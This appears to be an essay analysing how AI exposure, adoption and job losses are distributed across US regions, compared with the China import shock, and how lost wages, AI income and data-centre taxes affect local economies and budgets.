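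EIG also stresses that the workers exposed to AI are better educated than those who were highly exposed to Chinese imports, most of whom had no education beyond high school. Among workers in jobs where AI could do at least half of the tasks, most have a bachelor's degree and 43 per cent are in the best-paid third of earners. Fewer than 1 per cent of workers are in jobs where AI could do at least 90 per cent of the tasks, and nearly two-thirds of them are in the best-paid third. The most exposed places also have more graduates than average. Because graduates and well-paid workers coped best with the China shock, EIG expects AI to do less lasting damage.

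Digital Planet sees many of the same cities as future rust belts. It projects that AI will put 9.3 million of 151 million jobs, about 6 per cent, at risk within two to five years. Depending on how fast employers adopt AI, the number could range from 2.7 million (about 2 per cent) to 19.5 million (about 13 per cent). The share of jobs at risk is 18 per cent in the information industry and under 1 per cent in hotels and restaurants. San Jose has the highest share of any metropolitan area, 9.9 per cent according to The Fletcher School at Tufts, which houses Digital Planet. The university towns of Durham-Chapel Hill, Boulder, Ithaca, Madison and Ann Arbor are in the top 25.

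Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. EIG measures exposure, whereas Digital Planet tries to project losses, and its method exaggerates differences between occupations that exposure scores leave fairly modest. It takes records of what people use Claude and Microsoft Copilot for, and assumes that the most automated kind of task is already 25 per cent automated. It scales the other tasks to match, then moves each one five units along a logistic curve, an S-shaped path on which change starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. If $p$ is the automated share of a task today, the projected share is about

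$$p'=\frac{148\,p}{1+147\,p}$$

A task that is 1 per cent automated today is projected to become 60 per cent automated, while one at 0.1 per cent reaches only 13 per cent. The researchers convert these shares into job losses using a relationship that David Autor and Neil Thompson estimated from recent decades. They then reduce the losses for physical jobs, down to zero for the most physical ones. The projected loss for programmers is 55 per cent, so a city with many programmers stands out more on a map of these losses than on a map of exposure.

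It still stands out far less than the towns most exposed to Chinese imports, as the last column here shows.

| Map | Average | Highest | Highest divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIG, Chinese imports | average zone | top ten zones | 5.8 |
| EIG, AI exposure | average zone | top ten zones | 1.2 |
| Brookings, workers with half or more of their tasks affected | 35% of metropolitan workers | San Jose, 43% | 1.2 |
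| Indeed Hiring Lab, exposed skills in advertised jobs | 44 | San Jose, 59 | 1.3 |
| Digital Planet, projected job loss | 6.2% | San Jose, 9.9% | 1.6 |

The ratios are only roughly comparable, since a single top city will usually exceed the average of the top ten. But switching from exposure to projected loss raises the ratio only from about 1.3 to 1.6, far below 5.8. San Jose's projected losses are mildly concentrated by the definition used earlier.

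The size of Digital Planet's projection deserves much less trust than its ranking. The researchers chose the 25 per cent starting point and the five-unit step. They acknowledge in their methodology that those units have no set conversion into years, so the two-to-five-year horizon does not come from the curve. They also left out any jobs that AI might create, because they found the evidence too thin. That choice is defensible, but it makes 9.3 million an estimate of jobs lost before any gains. Some of those gains could well appear in San Jose, where AI firms do much of their hiring.

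The remaining disagreement, which exposure maps can't settle, is over whether educated places will recover. EIG thinks they will adapt as they have before, while Digital Planet's title implies that they might not.

### A flat map can hide a large loss

A ratio of 1.2 sounds harmless next to 5.8, but it leaves out how many workers are exposed in the first place. EIG's broadest definition of AI exposure covers 27 per cent of American workers. Multiplying each national share by its ratio gives a rough idea of the share of exposed workers in the worst-hit places:

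- For Chinese imports, 5 per cent × 5.8 = 29 per cent.
- For AI, 27 per cent × 1.2 = 32 per cent.

This sum is only an illustration. Working in an industry where imports surged is not the same risk as having a job in which AI could speed up half the tasks. EIG's ratios also use the average commuting zone as their base, while the 5 and 27 per cent are shares of the national workforce. Still, the most exposed places could have similar shares of exposed workers in both cases, even though exposure to imports varied widely between places and exposure to AI varies little.

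Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the workers exposed to Chinese imports lose their jobs, and so do a quarter of those exposed to AI. Imports then eliminate about 7 per cent of jobs in the most exposed places and a little over 1 per cent in a place at the national average. AI eliminates about 8 per cent in the most exposed places and nearly 7 per cent in the average place. A furniture worker displaced by imports could therefore move somewhere that had lost few jobs, while a paralegal displaced by AI would find similar losses almost everywhere.

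Exposure varies little between places partly because so many workers are exposed. If 27 per cent of all workers are exposed, no place can have more than 3.7 times the national share, because its own share can't exceed 100 per cent. If 5 per cent were exposed, the limit would be 20 times. But 1.2 is far below even 3.7, so the main reason must be that exposed work is widespread. Every sizeable town has schools, clinics, banks and a county office, all of which employ people to write, file and answer questions.

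EIG thinks a fast and very large job loss is unlikely. It argues that building enough data centres will take time, that the economy would be growing quickly, and that a central bank can respond to a national slump in a way it could not respond to a local one in Hickory. The last argument is only partly right. Lower interest rates help when people have stopped spending, but they would do much less for a paralegal if employers could get the same work from software for a few dollars. EIG accepts that comparisons with the China shock would be pointless in such an extreme case.

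If the jobs exposed to AI are spread evenly across regions, AI is more likely to weaken the bargaining power of workers in general than to leave a few regions abandoned.

### Exposed workers who would struggle to find other work

Exposure maps count a software developer with a year's savings and a school secretary with none as equally at risk. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, separate them with an index of adaptive capacity, meaning how well workers could cope with losing a job. The index covers 356 occupations and gives equal weight to four things:

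- the savings that workers could readily draw on;
- how closely their skills match those of other jobs, with extra weight for occupations that the government expects to grow;
- how densely employment clusters in the areas where they live;
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

Of the 37.1 million US workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with an above-average capacity to adapt to job loss, according to Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 per cent of all workers, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for this capacity. The largest of these occupations are office clerks (2.5 million), general secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million) and medical secretaries and administrative assistants (831,000).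 About 86 per cent of the 6.1 million are women.

These workers make up the highest shares of local jobs in small college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky, because universities and state offices employ many clerks. Their share is only 2.9 per cent in San Jose and 3.1 per cent in Seattle, below the average of 3.9 per cent, although the general exposure maps would suggest otherwise. Digital Planet's list also includes college towns, but Ann Arbor is probably on that list because of its analysts and programmers, while Laramie is probably on this one because of its office staff.

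These jobs are also spread fairly evenly. Their share of employment runs from 2.4 to 6.9 per cent across 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas, and nine areas in ten fall between 3.1 and 5.2 per cent. The highest share is about 1.8 times the average. If all of these jobs disappeared, the worst-affected area would lose about 7 per cent of its employment, and the people losing those jobs would be ones who find it hard to get other work.

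The gap between small and large places may be wider than that. Manning and Aguirre score occupations rather than individuals, so a secretary in Laramie gets the same adaptive capacity score as a secretary in Chicago, who has thousands more employers nearby. On the other hand, a state government or public university has to satisfy a legislature as well as stay within its budget, so it may keep clerks whom a private insurer would let go.

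Manning and colleagues add a warning that also applies to EIG's optimism. Nearly all the evidence on who recovers from job loss comes from cases where one plant or industry shrank while others kept hiring. If AI displaces accountants, analysts and lawyers in the same few years, the jobs their skills transfer to easily will be disappearing too.

### Call centres and back offices

A map that averages exposure over hundreds of occupations can hide a town's dependence on one of them. A town with few programmers or lawyers but several large call centres could have ordinary overall exposure, yet suffer much as Hickory did if AI took over customer service first. The order in which AI displaces occupations therefore matters as much as the total. Digital Planet's projected losses are also concentrated, with half of them in just 26 occupations.

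Customer service is the most plausible candidate for such a cluster. Fortune (2026) cites a Brookings estimate that 86 per cent of customer service representatives' tasks have high automation potential. New England Public Media's *AI could decimate Phoenix's white-collar job market* (2026) describes Phoenix as the country's longtime call-centre capital, where customer service, data entry and payroll work have supported a large middle class. A smaller town that attracted a call centre after losing a factory would be more vulnerable than Phoenix because it has fewer other employers.

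The United States has about 2.75 million customer service jobs, down from 2.86 million in 2023, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). That is only about 2 per cent of the jobs Digital Planet analysed. But a town with five times the national share would have about 9 per cent of its jobs in customer service, and losing most of them would hurt the town badly.

Such a loss could also be hard to see. Between 30 and 45 per cent of call-centre staff leave each year, so an employer that stopped recruiting could lose a third of its workforce in about a year without laying anyone off. Local politicians would have little to organise against, with no closure announcement like the one in Youngstown. These losses may not happen even if much of the work could be automated, since employment in overseas call centres has held up so far.

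Back-office jobs are less geographically clustered. Bookkeepers, payroll clerks, human resources staff and customer service representatives hold tens of millions of jobs, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they work in every industry, in big cities and small towns, for large corporations and family businesses. Most of this work is spread about as widely as employment itself, although some towns have one large claims-processing or payroll centre. Back-office work is also about as exposed to AI as programming. By Anthropic's measure, language models could in principle help with 90 per cent of tasks in office and administrative jobs and 94 per cent in computing and mathematics, though actual use is much lower.

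### How robots would change the map

All of these maps concern AI that works with words, numbers and code. Sartor and colleagues built a similar index for robots. They divided robotics into 16 capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over uneven ground, and had a language model rate how closely each one relates to the 52 human abilities in O\*NET. They then scored each occupation by how heavily it relies on those abilities. Pile-driver operators, sewing-machine operators and lorry drivers rank near the top, while telemarketers, who are among the workers most exposed to language models, rank near the bottom.

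Ranking the 22 job families by exposure to robots gives almost the reverse of ranking them by exposure to AI, with a correlation of −0.93. Construction and mining jobs are the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to AI, and computing jobs are close to the opposite. The industries most exposed to robots include logging, road haulage, coal mining, textile mills and warehousing. Industries with high robot exposure employ 7 per cent of workers in the District of Columbia and 12 per cent in New York, but 23 per cent in Indiana, 24 per cent in Kentucky and 31 per cent in Wyoming. In New York City, 58 per cent of workers are in industries with high AI exposure and 62 per cent are in industries with low robot exposure.

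Sartor and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit because the index leaves out cost, safety rules and what robots can do today. Airline pilots, for example, are in the top twenty, although regulators are unlikely to let airlines replace them soon. The ranking is therefore better evidence than the exposure levels. States are too large to show whether robot exposure is as geographically concentrated as import exposure was, and a single industry can determine the score of a thinly populated county.

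Still, robots would undo much of EIG's case for optimism. Exposure to robots is highest in jobs that pay less and require less schooling. The kind of workers who hold these jobs recovered worst from the China shock, and many of the jobs are in regions that have already lost factories.

Timing would matter too. If AI began replacing office workers years before robots began replacing warehouse workers, Kentucky would seem safe for a while, and some displaced office workers might move there or take up manual trades where they live. Robots would later remove those options. The regional losses would then add up across the country, as the gradual argument requires, unless the office cities had recovered by the time the warehouses began to lose jobs.

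## Where AI is used and what has happened to local jobs so far

Exposure maps show where AI could do people's work, usage records show where people have begun using it for work, and employment figures may show whether jobs have been lost as a result. Americans in cities use AI about twice as much as those in rural areas, although the gap in use between states has narrowed. There is less evidence on jobs. The country has fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier trend would predict, but it is unclear how much of the shortfall AI caused or where those jobs would have been.

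### Use by state

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, publishes an index of how heavily each state uses it. For a state $s$, the index is

$$\text{AUI}_s=\frac{u_s}{p_s}$$

where $u_s$ is the state's share of national Claude use and $p_s$ is its share of the working-age population. A state with 2 per cent of the people and 4 per cent of the use scores 2. If people used Claude equally everywhere, every state would score 1.

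In the first state figures, from 2025, the District of Columbia had the highest score in the country, 3.82, followed by Utah, California and New York. Richer states used Claude more, but income left much of the variation unexplained. The kind of work people do seems to matter more. Document editing was unusually common in the District, and people in Hawaii asked for help with tourism tasks at twice the rate of other Americans. Anthropic's January 2026 report found that the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation between states.

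Use has since become more even across states. According to Anthropic's next report, the top five states' share of per-person use fell from 30 to 24 per cent between August 2025 and February 2026. This measure adds up the states' index scores without weighting them by population, so Wyoming counts as much as Texas. If per-person use were equal across the fifty states and the District of Columbia, any five would have about 10 per cent.

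Anthropic also estimated how long the rest of the gap would take to close. Its model assumes that every state moves towards a score of 1, closing the same proportion of its remaining gap each quarter:

$$\ln \text{AUI}_{s,t}=\beta \ln \text{AUI}_{s,t-1}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.99, a gap takes about 17 years to halve, roughly the pace at which major technologies spread across the United States in the twentieth century. Comparing August with November 2025 gave a $\beta$ of about 0.77, which would close nine-tenths of the gap in a little over two years. But chance errors can make states appear to converge, because a state that scores too high by luck in one sample will probably score lower in the next. Anthropic corrected for this by predicting each state's August score from its mix of occupations. The correction raised $\beta$ to as much as 0.89, which would lengthen the time to close nine-tenths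 of the gap to almost five years.

The January report therefore gave a range of two to five years. Anthropic revised the range to five to nine years after it had the February data. Three months was a weak basis for a forecast, as the January report warned, and six months is not much better. The assumption that all states will eventually reach the same score is also doubtful. If the number of programmers explains most of the difference between Virginia and West Virginia, the two states' use could differ for as long as their mix of jobs does. The main text of Anthropic's June 2026 report did not update the state comparison.

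The index also misses much of the use that could displace workers. It covers conversations in Claude's consumer app, and in February 42 per cent of those were personal and 12 per cent were coursework. Businesses that build Claude into their own software connect to it through a programming interface, and Anthropic does not break that traffic down by state. In November 2025 about three-quarters of this traffic was automation, in which Claude does a task with little human involvement, though that share had fallen sharply by February. Customer service has been a common use. If an insurer in Connecticut automates claims that people in a small Ohio town used to process, the town may lose jobs even if its residents never use the app.

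### Use by county

State averages combine college towns, cities and farmland, but *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) gives Microsoft's estimates for every American county. It estimates that 32.9 per cent of working-age people use AI in metropolitan counties, 21.8 per cent in counties with smaller towns and 16.2 per cent in rural ones. Among the largest metropolitan areas, Washington ranked first, and Dallas, Houston, Miami and Atlanta ranked high. Many of the lower-ranked areas were older industrial regions. Counties with more manufacturing had lower use even after the researchers adjusted for age, income and how urban the county was.

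Students account for some of the highest figures. Excluding very small counties, thirteen of the fifteen counties with the most use had an exceptionally large share of residents aged 18 to 24. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* names Williamsburg, Virginia, which has a large college, as a place where use rivals the highest in the world. We can learn very little from this about whether employers in Williamsburg are replacing workers.

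The estimates start from anonymised records of how people use Microsoft's software, mostly on desktop and laptop computers. The records show what share of regular users in a county used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot or another major AI service. In a populous county such as Maricopa, Arizona, the estimate depends largely on these records. Harding County, New Mexico, has 635 people, so its own records are nearly useless. For such places Misra and colleagues borrow information from elsewhere, with a model of the form

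$$\text{logit}(\mu_i)=\alpha+x_i^{\top}\beta+s_{\text{state}(i)}+u_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the rate of use in county $i$, and the logit function converts a share between 0 and 1 into a number of any size. The national baseline is $\alpha$. The next term is the predicted effect of the county's age structure and its urban or rural type, $s$ is an effect shared by the whole state, $u_i$ moves the county's estimate towards those of its neighbours, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation. The less data a county has, the more its estimate depends on these other sources of information. The researchers then adjust for access to devices and broadband, and scale the results to average Microsoft's national figure of about 31 per cent.

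As a result, the estimate for a very small rural county partly reflects what rural counties are usually like. If everyone in Harding County had taken up AI last year, the model would probably miss it. To test the method, Misra and colleagues removed one state at a time and predicted its counties from patterns in the others. For large counties, the predictions correlated at 0.88 with the full estimates and differed from them by 2.0 percentage points on average. This suggests the model is consistent, but the predictions and the full estimates both come from Microsoft's data, and there is no independent count of AI use by county to check them against.

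Relying on one firm's data can mislead in other ways. Microsoft's desktop records barely include people who do everything on a phone, and its adjustment for them is a guess about how they behave. Anthropic's figures overcount programmers, since Claude is especially popular for programming. California came third on Anthropic's index but is not among Microsoft's top five states (Maryland, Utah, Texas, Virginia and New Jersey). The gap between city and country is probably too wide for these biases to explain, but the exact ranking of places is probably unreliable.

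### What firms report

Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau surveys some of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample, so its figures do not depend on any one AI company. Its report *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that between 17 and 20 per cent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that the figure had risen to 24.6 per cent by early October.

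Counting businesses understates how many people work somewhere that uses AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment. If a town's one large hospital uses AI and its fifty small shops don't, adoption could be low as a share of firms but high when weighted by employment.

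Comparisons over time need care because the Census Bureau keeps changing its question about AI use, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. It then began asking about any business function, and the share answering yes roughly doubled, so a chart that ignored the change would show a false surge. Since October 2026 the question has referred to "Super Intelligence", to comply with an executive order. The wording stayed the same between those two changes, so the rise in AI use among firms with at least 250 employees, from about 30 per cent in February to about 40 per cent in October, is probably real.

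The state figures partly resemble Microsoft's. Voronoi's *Mapped AI Usage by US Businesses in 2026* (2026) puts Colorado highest, at 23.2 per cent, and West Virginia lowest, at 10.8 per cent. West Virginia is also among Microsoft's lowest states. But Poleg cautions in *Business AI use by state* that sampling error and withheld figures limit precise comparisons between states. Figures for large metropolitan areas are even less reliable. According to the education site Poets&Quants for Undergrads, the share of businesses using AI in Phoenix fell from 30.1 per cent in January to 21.5 per cent in July, while Tampa's rose by 14.9 points to 32.0 per cent. The Phoenix drop would mean that more than a quarter of the AI-using businesses there gave it up in six months, so small samples are a more likely explanation.

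Few firms that use AI report that it has changed the size of their workforce. In *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026), Garcia Luna of the Minneapolis Federal Reserve reports that about 96 per cent of AI-using companies saw no effect on total employment over the previous six months. Half of the rest had added staff and half had cut staff. Yet 10 per cent said AI was doing tasks that employees used to do.

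These answers are good evidence that AI had not caused mass layoffs by early 2026, but weaker evidence about displacement. A company that bought software instead of hiring ten people can truthfully report that its headcount has not changed. The percentages also count firms rather than workers, so a bank that cuts 2,000 jobs has the same weight as a bakery that hires an assistant.

### Comparing employment between places

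Two studies checked whether employment grew more slowly where AI had spread further in the years before ChatGPT, and they reached opposite conclusions.

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2023) compares American commuting zones between 2000 and 2020. It measures the spread of AI by the growth of AI-related occupations, using a shift-share measure like the one for Chinese imports. Zones more exposed to AI had worse employment growth. The damage came more through services than manufacturing and was greatest for low-skilled and production workers, while the best-paid workers gained.

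*Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (Guarascio, Reljic and Stöllinger, 2023) examines employment in European regions from 2011 to 2018. Regions with a larger share of workers in AI-exposed occupations had better employment outcomes on average, after the researchers controlled for other influences on supply and demand.

The studies may conflict because they measure different things. Growth in AI occupations is a sign that firms are adopting the technology. A high share of exposed jobs mostly means that a region has a lot of office work, which was expanding in the 2010s for reasons that had little to do with AI. I would therefore put somewhat more weight on the American result, though AI specialists also tend to arrive alongside other software that could displace workers. Both studies compare places, so like the studies of Chinese imports they cannot give a national total. The AI of those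 years mostly made predictions, such as which customers would repay a loan, and could not draft a letter or answer a customer's complaint.

Exposure to newer AI differs so little from place to place that its effect on local jobs is harder to detect than the effect of Chinese imports was. Suppose AI had already eliminated 2 per cent of jobs in the average commuting zone, and that losses rose in proportion to exposure. The Economic Innovation Group puts exposure in the ten most exposed zones at 1.2 times the average, so those zones would have lost 2.4 per cent of jobs. With the ratio of 5.8 for Chinese imports, they would have lost 11.6 per cent. A bad year for software firms in San Jose or a round of federal job cuts in Washington could easily hide a gap of 0.4 percentage points. If economists compare metropolitan areas and find no difference, AI may still have eliminated jobs in all of them.

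### The missing white-collar jobs

The national figures avoid that problem, but they make it harder to identify the cause. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs*, by Irwin and Brown (2026) for the news site Axios, reports that extending the 2005 to 2019 trend gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual number of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

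The 1.5 million gap depends heavily on the trend line. It would disappear if expected white-collar employment growth after 2019 were about 0.7 percentage points a year lower. The fall of 700,000 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a trend, but it is measured from near the end of a hiring boom. The researchers name higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic-era hiring as possible causes alongside AI.

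Job advertisements provide slightly more evidence that AI is responsible. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021. Across the broader economy, that share barely changed. But the industries that use AI most include information and professional services, and technology firms were among those that hired most heavily during the pandemic. Firms that hired too many people then might cut entry-level recruitment first, even without AI.

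In an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 Claude users, over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job within a year above 60 per cent. Only 10 per cent thought they were likely to lose their own. These are opinions from an unrepresentative group, about 30 per cent of whom work in computing and mathematical jobs.

The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs compares one national total with one national trend, so it can't be used to tell where those jobs would have been. Dividing them among areas in proportion to white-collar employment would only produce another exposure map. Calculating a separate trend for each area would be better, though local trends are much less stable than national ones. San Jose's trend before 2019, for example, reflects a technology boom that might have ended anyway. Remote work has also let people take office jobs to other cities, so a job that moved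 from San Francisco to Boise would look like a missing job in San Francisco.

### Why nobody notices a job that never existed

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US say the missing workers "aren't being laid off", because employers never hired them. Such losses are hard to see from inside a town. A town with 4,000 white-collar jobs and the same proportional shortfall as the country would be about 190 jobs short, spread over several years and perhaps dozens of employers. In Youngstown, by contrast, thousands of steelworkers learned in one day that their mill would close.

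A closure also produces records and a group of people with a shared grievance. Federal law requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff, which gives officials and unions time to respond. Employers don't have to give notice when they decide not to advertise a job. The people who would have filled it don't know they missed out, and they have no former colleagues to organise with.

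The people who miss out on a town's jobs may not live there. A graduate from Stillwater who fails to find a first job in Dallas might move back in with their parents, so a job lost in Dallas leaves an unemployed graduate in Stillwater. Another might take a restaurant job and never appear in the unemployment figures. Dallas loses a newcomer who would have rented a flat and paid local taxes. The China shock also shrank the workforce of exposed places because fewer workers arrived, and economists needed linked records of individual workers to discover this.

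### Losing jobs and missing the gains

A place can fall behind because AI does work that its people used to do, or because firms elsewhere use AI to become more productive while its own firms don't. These risks affect different places. Washington and San Jose have many jobs exposed to AI and use it heavily, so they risk losing work but are well placed to share in the gains. A farming county in Montana is less likely to lose jobs directly to language models for now, but its businesses could lose customers to competitors who use them.

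The figures on AI use are mainly relevant to whether places are missing out on its benefits. Rural counties use AI less, but the figures do not establish that this has made them poorer. Garcia Luna reports that businesses not planning to use AI most often said it did not apply to what they do, and many of them may be right. A logging firm, for example, loses little by not using a chatbot. Roughly a fifth said they lacked knowledge of what AI can do, and these businesses are the most likely to be missing something useful.

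An early lead in using AI could last if people get better with practice. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about 10 per cent higher than that of newer users. A gap of about 4 percentage points remained when it compared people in the same country doing the same kind of task with similar models. Practice may explain this gap, but so could unsuccessful users leaving the data when they stopped using Claude. If practice is the reason, West Virginia could match Virginia's rate of use in nine years and still get less out of AI.

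The job figures point to a national shortfall, but they don't identify any region where AI has eliminated most of the work. So far, the data show unequal use much more clearly than unequal job loss. Some places could have little AI use and still lose jobs to it. If a company's headquarters automates the work of a distant call centre, the call centre's town loses jobs to AI that hardly anyone there uses, and the savings go to the company.

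Places that lag in AI use would not protect their jobs by catching up, and might lose them faster. When a rural accountant or county office starts using AI, local people may get cheaper and quicker service, but the employer may also stop hiring clerks. A county that lags behind keeps those jobs for longer, and local employers still need its people, but its productivity is lower and its pay probably is too.

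## Where AI income settles and what happens to local budgets

When an employer replaces a worker with AI, the worker's town loses those wages, and the employer pays a smaller amount to companies that are probably elsewhere. How much poorer the town becomes depends largely on who keeps the savings. Funding for its schools and police then depends on what the town can still tax and how much money other governments send.

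### Following the money from 1,000 jobs

Imagine a town of 20,000 people with 10,000 jobs, each paying $60,000 a year. An insurer from another state employs 1,000 of these workers to process claims, and then replaces them all with AI. Some further assumptions, chosen for round numbers, are needed:

- A quarter of the workers' pay went on federal and state taxes and savings, and 5 per cent went on local taxes.
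- They spent the rest, and half of that spending stayed with local shops, landlords and services.
- The AI costs a fifth as much as the workers did.

The lost wages come to $60 million a year. The workers used to pay $3 million of this in local tax and spend $42 million, half of it in the town, so the town loses $3 million in tax and $21 million in sales and rents. If every dollar of lost sales leads local businesses and their staff to spend 30 cents less in the town, the $21 million loss grows to about $30 million. If half of the claims workers find local work at $40,000, their new pay replaces a third of the lost wages.

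The insurer now pays $12 million for AI and saves $48 million. What the town gets from that saving depends on who keeps it.

| Who keeps the $48 million | What reaches the town |
|---|---|
| Shareholders elsewhere | Almost nothing |
| Customers across the country, through lower premiums | About $3,000 in total |
| A local owner, if the employer were a local firm | Up to $48 million in profit |

The $3,000 is so small because $48 million shared among all Americans is about 14 cents each. The town would also benefit from cheaper insurance, banking and software when employers elsewhere automate. But lower prices would make up for its $24 million loss only if about 8,500 offices of the same size automated and passed on all their savings. That would involve 8.5 million jobs, close to Digital Planet's projection of 9.3 million jobs that could be at risk nationwide.

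If the owner is local, the town's total income falls by only $12 million, but a few people now receive most of the money that used to support 1,000 households, and they may invest it elsewhere. A county hospital that automated its billing could spend the savings on nurses. The town fares worst when the employer is a branch office, as many call centres and claims offices are.

### Why AI firms cluster

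The insurer's $12 million goes to the company that developed the AI, which pays a cloud company to run it. The cloud company buys chips and electricity, and any profit left at each stage belongs to shareholders. None of these companies needs an office in the town. An AI developer can serve every town in the country from one city, unlike banks, which used to need branches near their customers.

AI developers have strong reasons to choose the same few cities. Researchers want to live where several employers could hire them, and employers want to be near those researchers. Investors prefer to back firms they can visit. People also spread unpublished knowledge when they change jobs or meet socially. A city's early lead therefore tends to grow. Stanford and Berkeley trained many of the researchers who gave the San Francisco Bay Area its lead, and companies such as Alphabet and Nvidia have invested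 heavily there.

Brookings' *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven* reports that thirty metropolitan areas accounted for two-thirds of the country's AI-related job advertisements in 2025. Thirty large metropolitan areas would have a big share of almost any kind of job, so this is less concentrated than it sounds. The early market for generative AI was much more concentrated. In *Building AI cities*, Muro, Jacobs and Liu (2023) found that San Francisco, San Jose, New York, Los Angeles, Boston and Seattle had 47 per cent of generative AI job advertisements over ten months. About one American in seven lives in those six areas, so their share of the advertisements was more than three times their share of the population. Since exposure to AI varies little between places, jobs developing AI may be much more concentrated than the jobs AI threatens.

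The developers' jobs will probably spread, but slowly. Brookings cites research by the economist Aakash Kalyani and colleagues, who estimate that a new technology can take around 50 years to disperse fully. Even as it spreads, the places that pioneered it keep a large share of the most skilled jobs for decades. Freely available AI models could speed this up by letting firms in other cities build products without first training a model. A Louisville firm that adapts such a model for hospitals, for example, would keep some of the income in the city.

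Shareholders live in more places than AI researchers do, but they are still unevenly spread. Income from dividends, interest and rent makes up about a fifth of American personal income, and Route Fifty's *An Income Gap That Goes Beyond Wages* (2021) reports that fewer places were receiving it. The Columbian's *Wealth without working* puts this income at $24,100 per person in 2019 in King County, which contains Seattle, compared with $11,400 nationally. These figures exclude gains from selling shares, which can be worth far more than dividends to the owners of a fast-growing technology company. Some of the money reaches declining towns through pension funds, which may own shares in the companies whose AI replaces local workers.

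### Data centres as employers and taxpayers

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, are the part of the industry most likely to come to a small town. Building one employs electricians, pipefitters and concrete crews for a year or two. A finished data centre usually needs only dozens of technicians and guards, and its main local benefit is tax revenue.

That benefit can be large. Loudoun County, Virginia, a suburb of Washington, has more than 250 data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*. The county expected them to bring in $1.3 billion in tax in 2026, according to Sowers (2026) in *Virginia pushes back on data centers*. That is about $5 million per data centre, or roughly $3,000 per resident. One average Loudoun data centre would more than replace the $3 million in tax that the imaginary town lost, but it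 would not bring back the shops' customers.

It would also change where the town government's revenue came from. If an average data centre had 50 permanent workers, Loudoun would collect about $100,000 in tax for each of those jobs, while the town collected $3,000 for each claims job. A county funded this way resembles an oil state more than a grant-funded county does, because its revenue comes from valuable property on its own land that takes few people to run. Planetizen's *Data centers can bring in millions in tax revenue* describes a Virginia county that gets about 40 per cent of its general fund, which pays for schools and other essential services, from data centres. Loudoun's residents still have influence, however, and the county has begun to restrict building despite the revenue.

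Tax revenue from data centres may not last. Virginia counties tax the computers as well as the buildings, and computers lose value within a few years, so revenue falls unless companies keep replacing them. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) reports that Loudoun already faces the prospect of less revenue from data centres.

Virginia also gives up revenue to attract data centres by exempting their equipment from sales tax. Opponents told Sowers that the exemptions cost much more than the property tax that data centres generate. The state's actual loss depends on how many companies would have built there without the exemptions, because Virginia could not have taxed equipment installed in another state. In June 2026 Virginia approved the country's first statewide tax on the electricity that data centres use, but it kept the exemptions, which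 Taylor (2026) describes as a billion-dollar incentive in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*.

Loudoun County collects the property tax, but most of the sales tax lost to the exemption would have gone to the state, which could have spent it anywhere in Virginia. Loudoun was already one of the richest counties in the United States. A poor county in Virginia's old coalfields may therefore be helping to subsidize an industry whose taxes mostly fund services in Loudoun.

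### Falling revenue and service cuts

Most places that lose office jobs will not have a data centre to tax. The best evidence on what happens to their budgets comes from the China shock. *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods* (Feler and Senses, 2017) examines the finances of all local governments in each American commuting zone from 1990 to 2007. On average, these governments raised about 61 per cent of their revenue themselves and received the rest from other governments, mainly their state. Property tax made up around 80 per cent of local taxes.

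A lost job therefore reaches the budget mainly through house prices, which fall when local incomes do. Sales tax falls as well, because people spend less. For each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, compared with less exposed zones:

- typical house values fell by 5.4 per cent;
- the revenue that local governments raised themselves fell by 2.9 per cent per resident;
- spending on welfare fell by 7.7 per cent, on public housing by 6.8 per cent, on public transport by 2.4 per cent and on education by 0.9 per cent;
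- spending on police and fire services did not change measurably, but property crime rose by 3.5 per cent.

These losses are relative, since average house values and public spending also rose in the hardest-hit zones, but by less than elsewhere. Meanwhile, the need for public services grew faster in those zones. Poverty rose, and other research found that teenagers stayed in school longer because there were fewer jobs for people without qualifications. The number of pupils per teacher rose compared with other places.

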